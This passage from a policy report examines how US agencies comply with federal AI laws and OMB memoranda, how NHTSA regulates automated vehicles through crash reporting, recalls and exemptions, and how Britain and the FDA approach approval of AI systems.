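| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts are calculated from the percentages in the study. Its text gives 11 duties as carried out, but the percentages only work with 12, which is 27 per cent. That is a minimum, and the rate would be 84 per cent if agencies had also carried out every duty that the researchers couldn't confirm. The study gives trivial and important duties equal weight. It also makes no comparison with laws on other subjects, so it can't show whether agencies neglect their AI duties more than their other legal duties.

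OMB and the personnel office missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, including the one for guidance on buying and using AI. Agencies did better at completing the time-limited tasks in the executive orders, though often late.

The researchers' search for inventories produced firmer evidence, because agencies were required to publish them and an inventory that nobody could find would not meet that requirement. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had published none, but many of those may not have used any AI. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked separately at 49 bodies that an earlier survey had identified as AI users, and found that 23 had not published an inventory.

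Some published inventories also had obvious gaps. The Department of Homeland Security left out a facial recognition service that its Customs and Border Protection agency ran for travellers, although the service had a public website and six published privacy assessments. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses of AI, although one of its offices had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects.

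Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity, made worse by unclear instructions. In 2020, fewer than 2 per cent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into government, while about 60 per cent went into industry. But a shortage of specialists can't be the whole explanation. The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories employ many computer scientists, wrote "None" in every section of its plan. Several departments also published an inventory, or an explanation for not having one, within months of the researchers first releasing their findings in December 2022. They could probably have done so earlier if someone senior had asked. The researchers also suggest that officials may have doubted the inventory order would last, because Trump issued it after losing an election.

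### Biden's order and its revocation

GAO counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. These included appointing chief AI officers, recruiting specialists through a new task force, writing principles for employers who use AI, and preparing a separate policy for national security systems. The order also required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Most of the agencies' tasks had deadlines set in days, and the White House announced after 90, 180 and 270 days that agencies had finished everything then due. This was the administration's own tally, and many of the tasks ended when a document was published.

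OMB's guidance on government use of AI suggests that a president who wants something from the White House budget office can get it sooner than Congress can. OMB had 150 days to write the guidance and published it on the last day. The AI in Government Act had called for much the same guidance by October 2021, 29 months earlier, and GAO later accepted the new document as meeting most of that statute's requirements.

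This guidance stayed in force when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Brookings points out that the revocation did not deal with what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review those actions, and OMB replaced the guidance in April. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the replacement kept much of the original, including the chief AI officers, their council and a special procedure for risky systems.

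The law required some of this continuity. Both versions make agencies publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036 because the AI in Government Act requires it, and a separate statute requires the annual inventory. OMB could have dropped the special procedure for risky systems much more easily. It kept the procedure, which suggests that officials of both parties found it useful, or at least harmless.

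### The rules for risky systems

Under Biden, OMB's director issued the guidance *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024). OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; 2025). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls both "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures an agency can follow.

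An official applying either memorandum first asks whether the system is AI. The definition is wide and excludes no system for being too simple, but it leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. The official then asks whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Young's memorandum had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, while the 2025 version has a single category, "high-impact". Each memorandum lists uses that OMB presumes to be risky, such as medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and decisions about loans. The rules do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing requirements.

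Before using a risky system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, its expected benefit, the quality of its data and the harm it might do. If the vendor won't share the code or the data, the agency has to test from outside, for example by sending the system queries and studying the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help to build the system must review the work. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators, keep people responsible for important decisions, and give those affected a way to appeal.

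The 2025 version adds an analysis of costs, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The signature is a real improvement, since it gives auditors a person to ask. Most of the other changes loosen the rules:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a listed use is not risky after all | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment; OMB hears within 30 days | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB hears if it asks |
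| Comparing performance across demographic groups | A duty for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | A duty, with exceptions such as active investigations | No separate duty |
| Choosing a human instead | A right where practicable, but not in fraud detection | Only in pilots, where possible |
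| Pilots | A last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for compliance | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the newer approach as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. It argues that safeguards such as risk assessments and appeals affect whether people trust the government's AI, especially in a programme like Medicare, where patients may suspect that the software is meant to cut costs.

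The rules on waivers hardly changed. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding, in writing, that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must review it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, where the law allows.

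An agency must stop using a system that does not comply and has no waiver, but the agency itself decides whether the system complies. Neither memorandum provides for fines, and Young states that hers creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a faulty system can't sue simply because an agency skipped a test. Enforcement depends on OMB, auditors and how willing a chief AI officer is to challenge colleagues.

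### A fraud model under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency wants to find fraudulent claims for a housing benefit. Under both memoranda, a model that learns from past cases and gives each claim a score is AI, even if it's very basic. A check that flags any address with more than ten claims is not, because a person wrote the rule.

OMB's 2024 and 2025 lists of risky AI uses both include detecting fraud against government services. An agency that uses AI to score claims for fraud might object that the score only decides which claims an investigator reads first. In 2024 this would have been hard to argue, because the list covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, and only the chief AI officer could grant an exception. In 2025 OMB limited the list to AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so an official could now argue that the decision rests on the investigator's file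 and not on the score. However, OMB says that a system with a person in charge can still be high-impact.

If the rules apply, the agency must write an impact assessment that states what the model should achieve, such as recovering a certain sum each year, and compares that with the existing process. It must also examine the data. Records of past fraud cases show whom investigators caught, which depends on whom they chose to investigate. If they used to concentrate on one city, the model may learn to flag people because they live there. Young asks agencies to train such models on an outcome that they can measure reliably and that represents what they really want to know.

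The next step is testing. In a test on 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, the model might catch 800 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the honest ones, which is 4,950. About six in seven flagged claims would then be honest. The agency may reasonably accept this if a flag means that an investigator spends ten minutes on the file. If a flag stops the payment for two months, thousands of honest families may fall behind with the rent, and the agency would struggle to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

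Under Young's rules, the agency must also compare the model's errors across demographic groups. It might find, for example, that the model wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest claims in one group and 9 per cent in another. If the agency can't reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination enough, it must stop using the model for decisions. The 2025 assessment still covers civil rights and planned measures against discrimination, but an agency could complete it without making this comparison.

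Claimants can't opt out under either version, and the agency does not have to consult the people it is investigating. Young expects an agency to consider asking outside experts or civil society groups about the technology, and to tell a claimant when AI has led it to treat a claim as fraudulent. The 2025 version keeps the right to a human review and an appeal "when appropriate" but has no separate duty to tell the claimant. A claimant who doesn't know that a model flagged the claim can still appeal, but is unlikely to question the model.

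The chief AI officer might waive the notice under the 2024 rules, on the ground that early warnings would help organised fraudsters destroy evidence. To do so, the officer would need a written risk assessment specific to this model. If monitoring later showed that wrongful flags had doubled after the agency redesigned its claim form, the agency would have to retrain the model, add human checks or switch it off.

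### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. In July it announced that it was expanding the work. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact under OMB's definition. SBA managers replied that it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

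The inspector general has the stronger argument because OMB's list names fraud detection and loans. The managers might have had a better case under the exemption for pilots, but that exemption requires a certificate from the chief AI officer and a central record. The pilot was not in the SBA's inventory. The SBA had also not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact systems. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

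The GAO found that the SBA published no inventory of its AI uses for any year from 2021 to 2024, MeriTalk reports. The SBA's first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them close to full operation. The agency had introduced a machine-learning tool to detect pandemic loan fraud in 2021, as FedScoop notes, but had since stopped using it. No public inventory covered the tool while it was running, when a borrower wrongly suspected of fraud would have needed to know about it.

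Disputes about what counts as high-impact are likely to spread. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of high-impact uses includes screening people before employment. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's evaluation is not a principal basis for the hiring decision. That may be true when a recruiter reads every application, but it is much less plausible when the recruiter reads only those the software ranked highest.

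### Audits and inventories since 2023

GAO's 2023 audit of 23 large civilian agencies found somewhat better compliance than the Stanford study had a year earlier. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI, but only about 200 were in operation and most of the others were still planned. Fifteen of the 20 agencies' inventories had missing or wrong information, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. The results were better partly because GAO looked at large agencies, while the Stanford study included many small ones.

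GAO made 35 recommendations and has followed up on them. By July 2024 the personnel office had published its overdue list of programmes that lend staff between agencies, with advice on using them to bring in AI experts. It still had not created or updated a job category for AI work, three years after it was due to give Congress a plan for one. Homeland Security sent GAO a new inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

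GAO counted 94 AI-related requirements for agencies in laws, orders and guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, grew about ninefold at a selected group of agencies. Brookings finds that the scale and pace of adoption vary greatly between agencies. These figures depend on inventories, so some of the growth may come from better reporting.

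The shortage of experts now affects purchasing too. In a GAO review of how agencies buy AI, officials said that they had trouble finding data scientists to judge contractors' proposals and that the costs of AI were hard to understand. These agencies did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases. An agency that can't judge a proposal will also find it hard to judge the vendor's test results, which both memoranda rely on agencies to do.

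### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress tried another way of getting recommendations carried out by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and included draft legal text for many of its proposals. Members of Congress could put this text straight into a bill, usually the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

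How many of the proposals became law depends on how one counts, because Congress often passed only part of a proposal or was already working on it. The commission wanted a 40 per cent tax credit for building chip factories, and in 2022 Congress enacted one of 25 per cent. Congress had already authorised subsidies for chip factories two months before the commission's final report appeared. The commission's plan to double civilian spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, failed almost immediately. The government would have spent $4 billion in 2023 on that schedule, but according to GAO the president asked for $1.8 billion. Congress has not created the proposed digital service academy, a university to train technologists for government.

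Draft text probably helped most with proposals that were cheap and specific. It saves legislators from writing a clause themselves, but a university would still need funding and a decision about who would control it.

### Influence and resemblance

One of the commission's successes is well documented. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires OMB to consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when it writes guidance for agencies, and cites the document by title. Young names the act as a basis for M-24-10. The inventories can be traced just as clearly from Trump's 2020 order to the 2022 statute and then to both memoranda. In each case, a later text refers to the earlier one or carries out its instructions.

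No such link connects the 2016 White House report to these rules, though some of them closely resemble its recommendations. In recommendation 16, the National Science and Technology Council asked agencies for extra care and evidence when AI affects individuals, and an impact assessment is a good way to provide both. But the opening of M-24-10 cites two statutes and Biden's order as its basis, not the 2016 report. The idea could have come from elsewhere, such as Canada, which adopted impact assessments for automated government decisions in 2019. Similarly, the advice to regulators in M-21-06 resembles the council's rule about relying on existing law and avoiding needless cost. American presidents have told regulators to weigh costs against benefits since 1981, so both documents may follow that tradition.

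Officials who worked on the 2016 report may have carried its ideas into later jobs, but establishing that would take interviews or drafts. On recommendation 17, even the resemblance is weak. The council wanted agencies to review the terms of grants that pay for AI in states and cities. Young encourages but does not require agencies to consider the new safeguards when they set conditions for grants. A state could therefore buy a fraud model with federal money and skip the tests that a federal agency would have to run, unless the terms of the grant required them.

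## Automated driving and the US road safety regulator

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council noted that carmakers, unlike American airlines, had no industry-wide system for sharing data about safety incidents. National records covered only fatal crashes, and states and cities recorded the rest inconsistently, if at all. The council warned that without reports of minor crashes and near misses, developers have to drive many more miles to find out whether an automated car is safe. It recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers on sharing more data.

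NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, relied on voluntary guidance until 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes. The order has led to investigations and a fine, but NHTSA still has no standard for how well an automated car must drive.

### Manufacturers certify their own cars

NHTSA writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The agency does not approve cars before they go on sale, unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which does so for many medical products. NHTSA later buys some models and tests them. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency and repair the cars free of charge. If NHTSA suspects a defect that the company has not reported, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a longer engineering analysis. The agency may then request a recall and finally order one.

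The standards cover equipment, and many of them assume that a person is driving. The brake standard sets the distance in which a car must stop. Whether an automated system brakes at the right moment is "an independent question", NHTSA said when it proposed changes to the standard in June 2026, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey of the year's rules by the law firm Covington. No federal standard covers that question yet. A company can therefore install driving software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, certify the car and run it without a driver if the state allows it. If the company leaves out the pedals, it needs NHTSA's permission before launch.

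### From proposed approval powers to voluntary guidance

In September 2016 NHTSA published the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which asked developers to send a letter covering 15 subjects. The subjects included how the company had tested its system, on which roads and in what weather the system could drive, and what the car would do if the system failed. The letter was voluntary, though the agency was considering a rule to require it.

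The policy also listed powers that Congress might give NHTSA. The strongest was approval before sale, under which a company could not sell an automated system until it passed the agency's tests. In a milder version, manufacturers would keep certifying ordinary parts such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA would approve only the automation. Other powers would let the agency order dangerous cars off the road immediately and regulate software updates after sale. NHTSA acknowledged that approval could take a lot of time and labor, as aviation officials had spent eight years and about 200,000 staff hours certifying the Boeing 787 airliner.

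Congress granted none of these powers, and in September 2017, under President Trump, NHTSA replaced the policy with guidance that no longer proposed them. NHTSA cut the 15 subjects to 12 and invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". It stated that there was no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism. Companies chose what to disclose and used no common measurements, so readers could not compare the self-assessments.

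In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not published a self-assessment. The NTSB investigated and recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. The agency last supplemented the 2017 guidance in 2020, Covington notes, and was still working on a replacement in 2026.

### The crash-reporting order

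On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The 1966 vehicle safety statute already allowed the agency to require reports from "any person", so the order needed no new law or regulation. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) describes the order as a use of existing authority to gather more information about new technology in cars.

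The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but a human driver must pay attention the whole time. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. NHTSA sends the order to named companies, and only those companies have to report. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Qualcomm. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets these deadlines:

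| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000, and some cheaper damage | 15th of the following month | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that margin, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control back to the driver a moment earlier. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a newspaper or a lawsuit and has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

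Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a first relaxation, which gave them five days for less serious crashes. In April 2025 NHTSA extended the five-day deadline to all serious crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of crashes in which a Level 2 car needed only a tow. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, describes these changes as part of a new federal framework meant to speed up the development of automated cars. Five days is probably soon enough for spotting a pattern of defects, but less so for an investigator who wants to see the car before anyone repairs it.

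The order lapses in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version. The law firm Sidley pointed out that in 2025 the Department of Transportation still listed a rule that would make most of the order permanent. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to extend its approval of the reporting forms by three years.

The reports do prompt investigations. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas, after reading its crash reports and watching video of several incidents. According to Covington, the agency doubted that the system could competently change lanes, respond to other vehicles, and avoid stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

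### What the crash data leave out

The order defines a crash as a physical impact. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if it contributed to another vehicle's collision, but companies need not report events in which nothing collides. Driving into closed freeway lanes, as Waymo's cars did in 2026, or past a stopped school bus is dangerous even when it causes no collision. Information about near misses was half of what the National Science and Technology Council found lacking in 2016, and NHTSA still gets it mainly from complaints, the press and its own inquiries. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items outside researchers would most like to read: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

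The largest gap is mileage, because the order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven with the system on. Suppose one fleet has 100 crashes in a year over 50 million miles, and another has 20 over 2 million miles. Judged by crash counts alone, the first fleet would look worse, even though it had two crashes per million miles and the second had ten.

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 reported crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, 273 of them Teslas. Tesla's drivers may have used the system more, or the system may have been worse. But Tesla also had more crashes to report because its cars send it crash data automatically, while many other carmakers learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA could make the counts easier to compare by amending the order to require monthly mileage figures. The statutory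 power it used to request crash reports looks broad enough to cover mileage.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Mileage also determines how much anyone can learn from a good safety record. The National Science and Technology Council put the American death rate at about one per 100 million miles of driving. Suppose that a fleet of automated cars has exactly this rate, and that deaths happen independently of one another. The probability that the fleet drives *n* miles without a death is then

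P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

where *r* is the death rate per mile. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, an examiner needs a record so good that a fleet with the human rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 2.996, so the fleet has to drive about 3 divided by *r*, or 300 million miles, without a death. The same formula produced the 265 million miles for Tutt's proposed standard, which allowed slightly more deaths. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years.

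If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles, and after two deaths it is about 630 million. Safe cars would also often fail. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of passing at 300 million miles. The chance is 22 per cent for a fleet twice as safe and about 75 per cent for one ten times as safe. If NHTSA had received approval powers in 2016 and used this test, it would have kept many cars that were safer than human drivers off the road.

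Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting events more common than deaths, such as injuries. For a type of injury that happens a hundred times as often as a death, they need only 3 million miles of driving. But they have to assume that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths, and they need reliable figures for human drivers, who often don't report small collisions.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025, and its fleet has grown a great deal since, so distance is no longer out of reach for the largest company. It is less clear how much those miles prove. Waymo drove most of them on city streets in good weather, whereas the national death rate includes rural highways, motorcycles and drunk drivers. The company also keeps changing its software, and old miles are evidence about a new version only if the update made nothing worse. Counting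 the deaths also takes judgement. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NHTSA would want a report of that crash, but few people would blame the Waymo.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

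Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. On 30 September 2024, almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision. In a separate case that November, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid $500,000. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis a month later.

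The reporting order worked in one respect, because it gave NHTSA grounds to punish Cruise for the omission. But the agency had depended on the company to describe what happened. California acted much faster because it could suspend Cruise's permit, and the suspension hurt the company far more than the fines. The maximum penalty of $139 million suggests NHTSA could have been much tougher.

### The Autopilot recall

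NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot shows how slow the recall process can be when a company disagrees. The agency opened it in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature drove into scenes where emergency vehicles were at work. It suspected Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but sent out software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers.

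NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and identifying 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could switch off part of the remedy. A company can carry out a recall cheaply and quickly through a software update, but this does little to shorten the dispute with the regulator before the company agrees to the recall.

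Drivers have continued to rely too heavily on automation since the recall. In March 2026 the NTSB blamed this overreliance for two fatal crashes of cars with Level 2 systems and recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. According to Covington, NHTSA had not responded by the middle of the year.

### A smaller agency

Investigations like these need engineers who can read software logs, and NHTSA has been losing staff. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the agency grew by 30 per cent under President Biden, to about 800 people. The layoffs of February 2025 mainly affected probationary staff, and the *Financial Times* reported that they fell disproportionately on those who assessed self-driving cars. This was awkward because Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting, also ran Tesla, which NHTSA was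 investigating.

Many more people then left through early retirement and similar schemes. That July, Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025) put the total loss at more than a quarter of staff. If that percentage applies to the staff who remained after February, NHTSA was left with fewer than about 580 people, roughly what it had before Biden's expansion. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that the department had cut no safety-critical employees. This is hard to check for automated cars, because NHTSA's March 2026 report to Congress on automated driving (NHTSA, 2026) described research on simulation, worn sensors and crash dummies in reclining seats, but gave no staff numbers.

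### Exemptions now, performance standards later

Most of NHTSA's rule-making in 2026 has aimed to remove obstacles to automated driving. Between March and June it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, to drop the brake pedal requirement for these cars, and to change where the tyre label goes. These limited changes make sense, since a car that nobody steers has no driver who needs a clear windscreen.

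Meanwhile a manufacturer of such cars needs an exemption. Applicants usually argue that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and NHTSA must publish the application and invite comments before it decides. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for exemptions from parts of eight standards and received them on 30 July 2026. The exemptions cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under oversight that can change as the technology develops, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides.

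This exemption is the closest NHTSA comes to approving a robotaxi before launch, and Zoox needed one only because its cars have no manual controls. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it amends the standards. The agency would then lose its only chance to set conditions before such a car carries paying passengers, unless it first writes rules on how the car must drive.

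Tesla may already have skipped this step when it certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026, the same week Tesla began offering rides in the car in Austin. *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Tesla had until 30 October to answer and that nothing further had emerged by early December. By then Tesla had extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

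NHTSA intends to write rules on driving. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants to define "behavioral competencies" with a test for each, and to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The law requires an objective standard, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its car passes. Such a standard is easy to write for stopping distances but hard to write for judgement in traffic. Developers can tune their software to the test scenes if NHTSA publishes them exactly, but if it varies them, a company can't be sure its car will pass. The agency has begun trial tests at mock intersections with movable dummy cars and pedestrians. It is also paying $5 million for a three-year industry consortium to develop the standards, which, counting from July 2026, would finish six months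 after Morrison's deadline.

In its last days, the Biden administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme of federal oversight for companies. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington reports that companies' comments had suggested few would join, while safety groups objected that a voluntary programme was too weak. Two days before the withdrawal, a United Nations body had approved a global regulation on automated driving with American support, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own procedure.

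### The bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft that a House subcommittee discussed in January would require a manufacturer to write a safety case for its driving system and submit it to NHTSA. This requirement resembles the 2016 idea of a safety letter, but would have legal force. But the manufacturer would certify its own safety case, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the draft would stop states from regulating vehicles with one on file, with a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use. California's power to suspend a permit was the quickest remedy in the Cruise case, so a broad ban on state regulation could weaken enforcement overall. The subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11, according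 to the tracking site CongressDocket.

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which the full committee approved by 48 votes to 1, is less ambitious. It would give NHTSA a year to decide on each exemption and require it to review its standards every four years. It would also address misleading claims about automation, a step Consumer Reports (2026) welcomes. Texas already has its own safety rules for driverless cars, which took effect in 2026, weeks after a Waymo car drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

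### Authorisation before use in Britain

Britain chose the approach that NHTSA had raised as a possibility in 2016. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, a car may legally drive itself only after the transport secretary has authorised it. The car must be able to travel safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the American death rate in the calculation above, because that rate includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers.

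Each authorised car has a company that is responsible for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. Officials can demand information, fine the company, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, so an omission like Cruise's would be an offence under the act itself. The act also provides for independent inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, so the government would not have to rely on the company's own account.

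Requiring authorisation delays deployment. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with limited pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026, by which time Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in American cities for years. Authorisation also does not remove the statistical problem, so officials will have to judge the first cars from simulations, track tests, supervised driving and records from abroad.

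## Medical software and the US Food and Drug Administration

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA can keep a risky product off the market until the company has shown that the product meets the legal standard. This power covers software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2019 the FDA has also developed a way to approve changes to AI software before the company makes them. But the FDA often has little evidence for its decisions, because most AI devices reach the market by being shown to be similar to earlier ones.

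### Three routes to the market

Some low-risk devices need no review. The others mostly take one of three routes:

| Route | Devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls that the FDA writes for that kind of device |
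| Premarket approval | The riskiest, including many implants | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, reviewed for the individual device |

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and the FDA checks that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. For example, a company with a program that looks for strokes on brain scans can choose an older stroke program as its predicate and show that the new one does about as well on stored scans. As Lee, Kramer and colleagues note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the company does not have to try the program on new patients.

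This route is quick and cheap, and reasonable for a device that differs little from a well-tested one. But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence pass from each device to the next. If nobody tested the first device properly, each later company can still truthfully say that its product is equivalent to the one before.

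All three routes are designed for devices that stay much the same after the FDA's decision. A company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter. That works for a surgical clamp, but a program that learns from data can improve whenever its maker has more data, and retraining it may well affect its safety. The company must then either apply to the FDA repeatedly or leave a worse version in use.

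### Approving changes in advance

In April 2019 the FDA proposed in a discussion paper that a company describe its planned changes to a device in the original application, together with the tests each change had to pass. The FDA would review this "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency authorised a heart ultrasound program with such a plan in February 2020, and made the idea a main part of its action plan for AI devices in January 2021.

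Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. A change that follows an authorised plan no longer needs a new application. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025).

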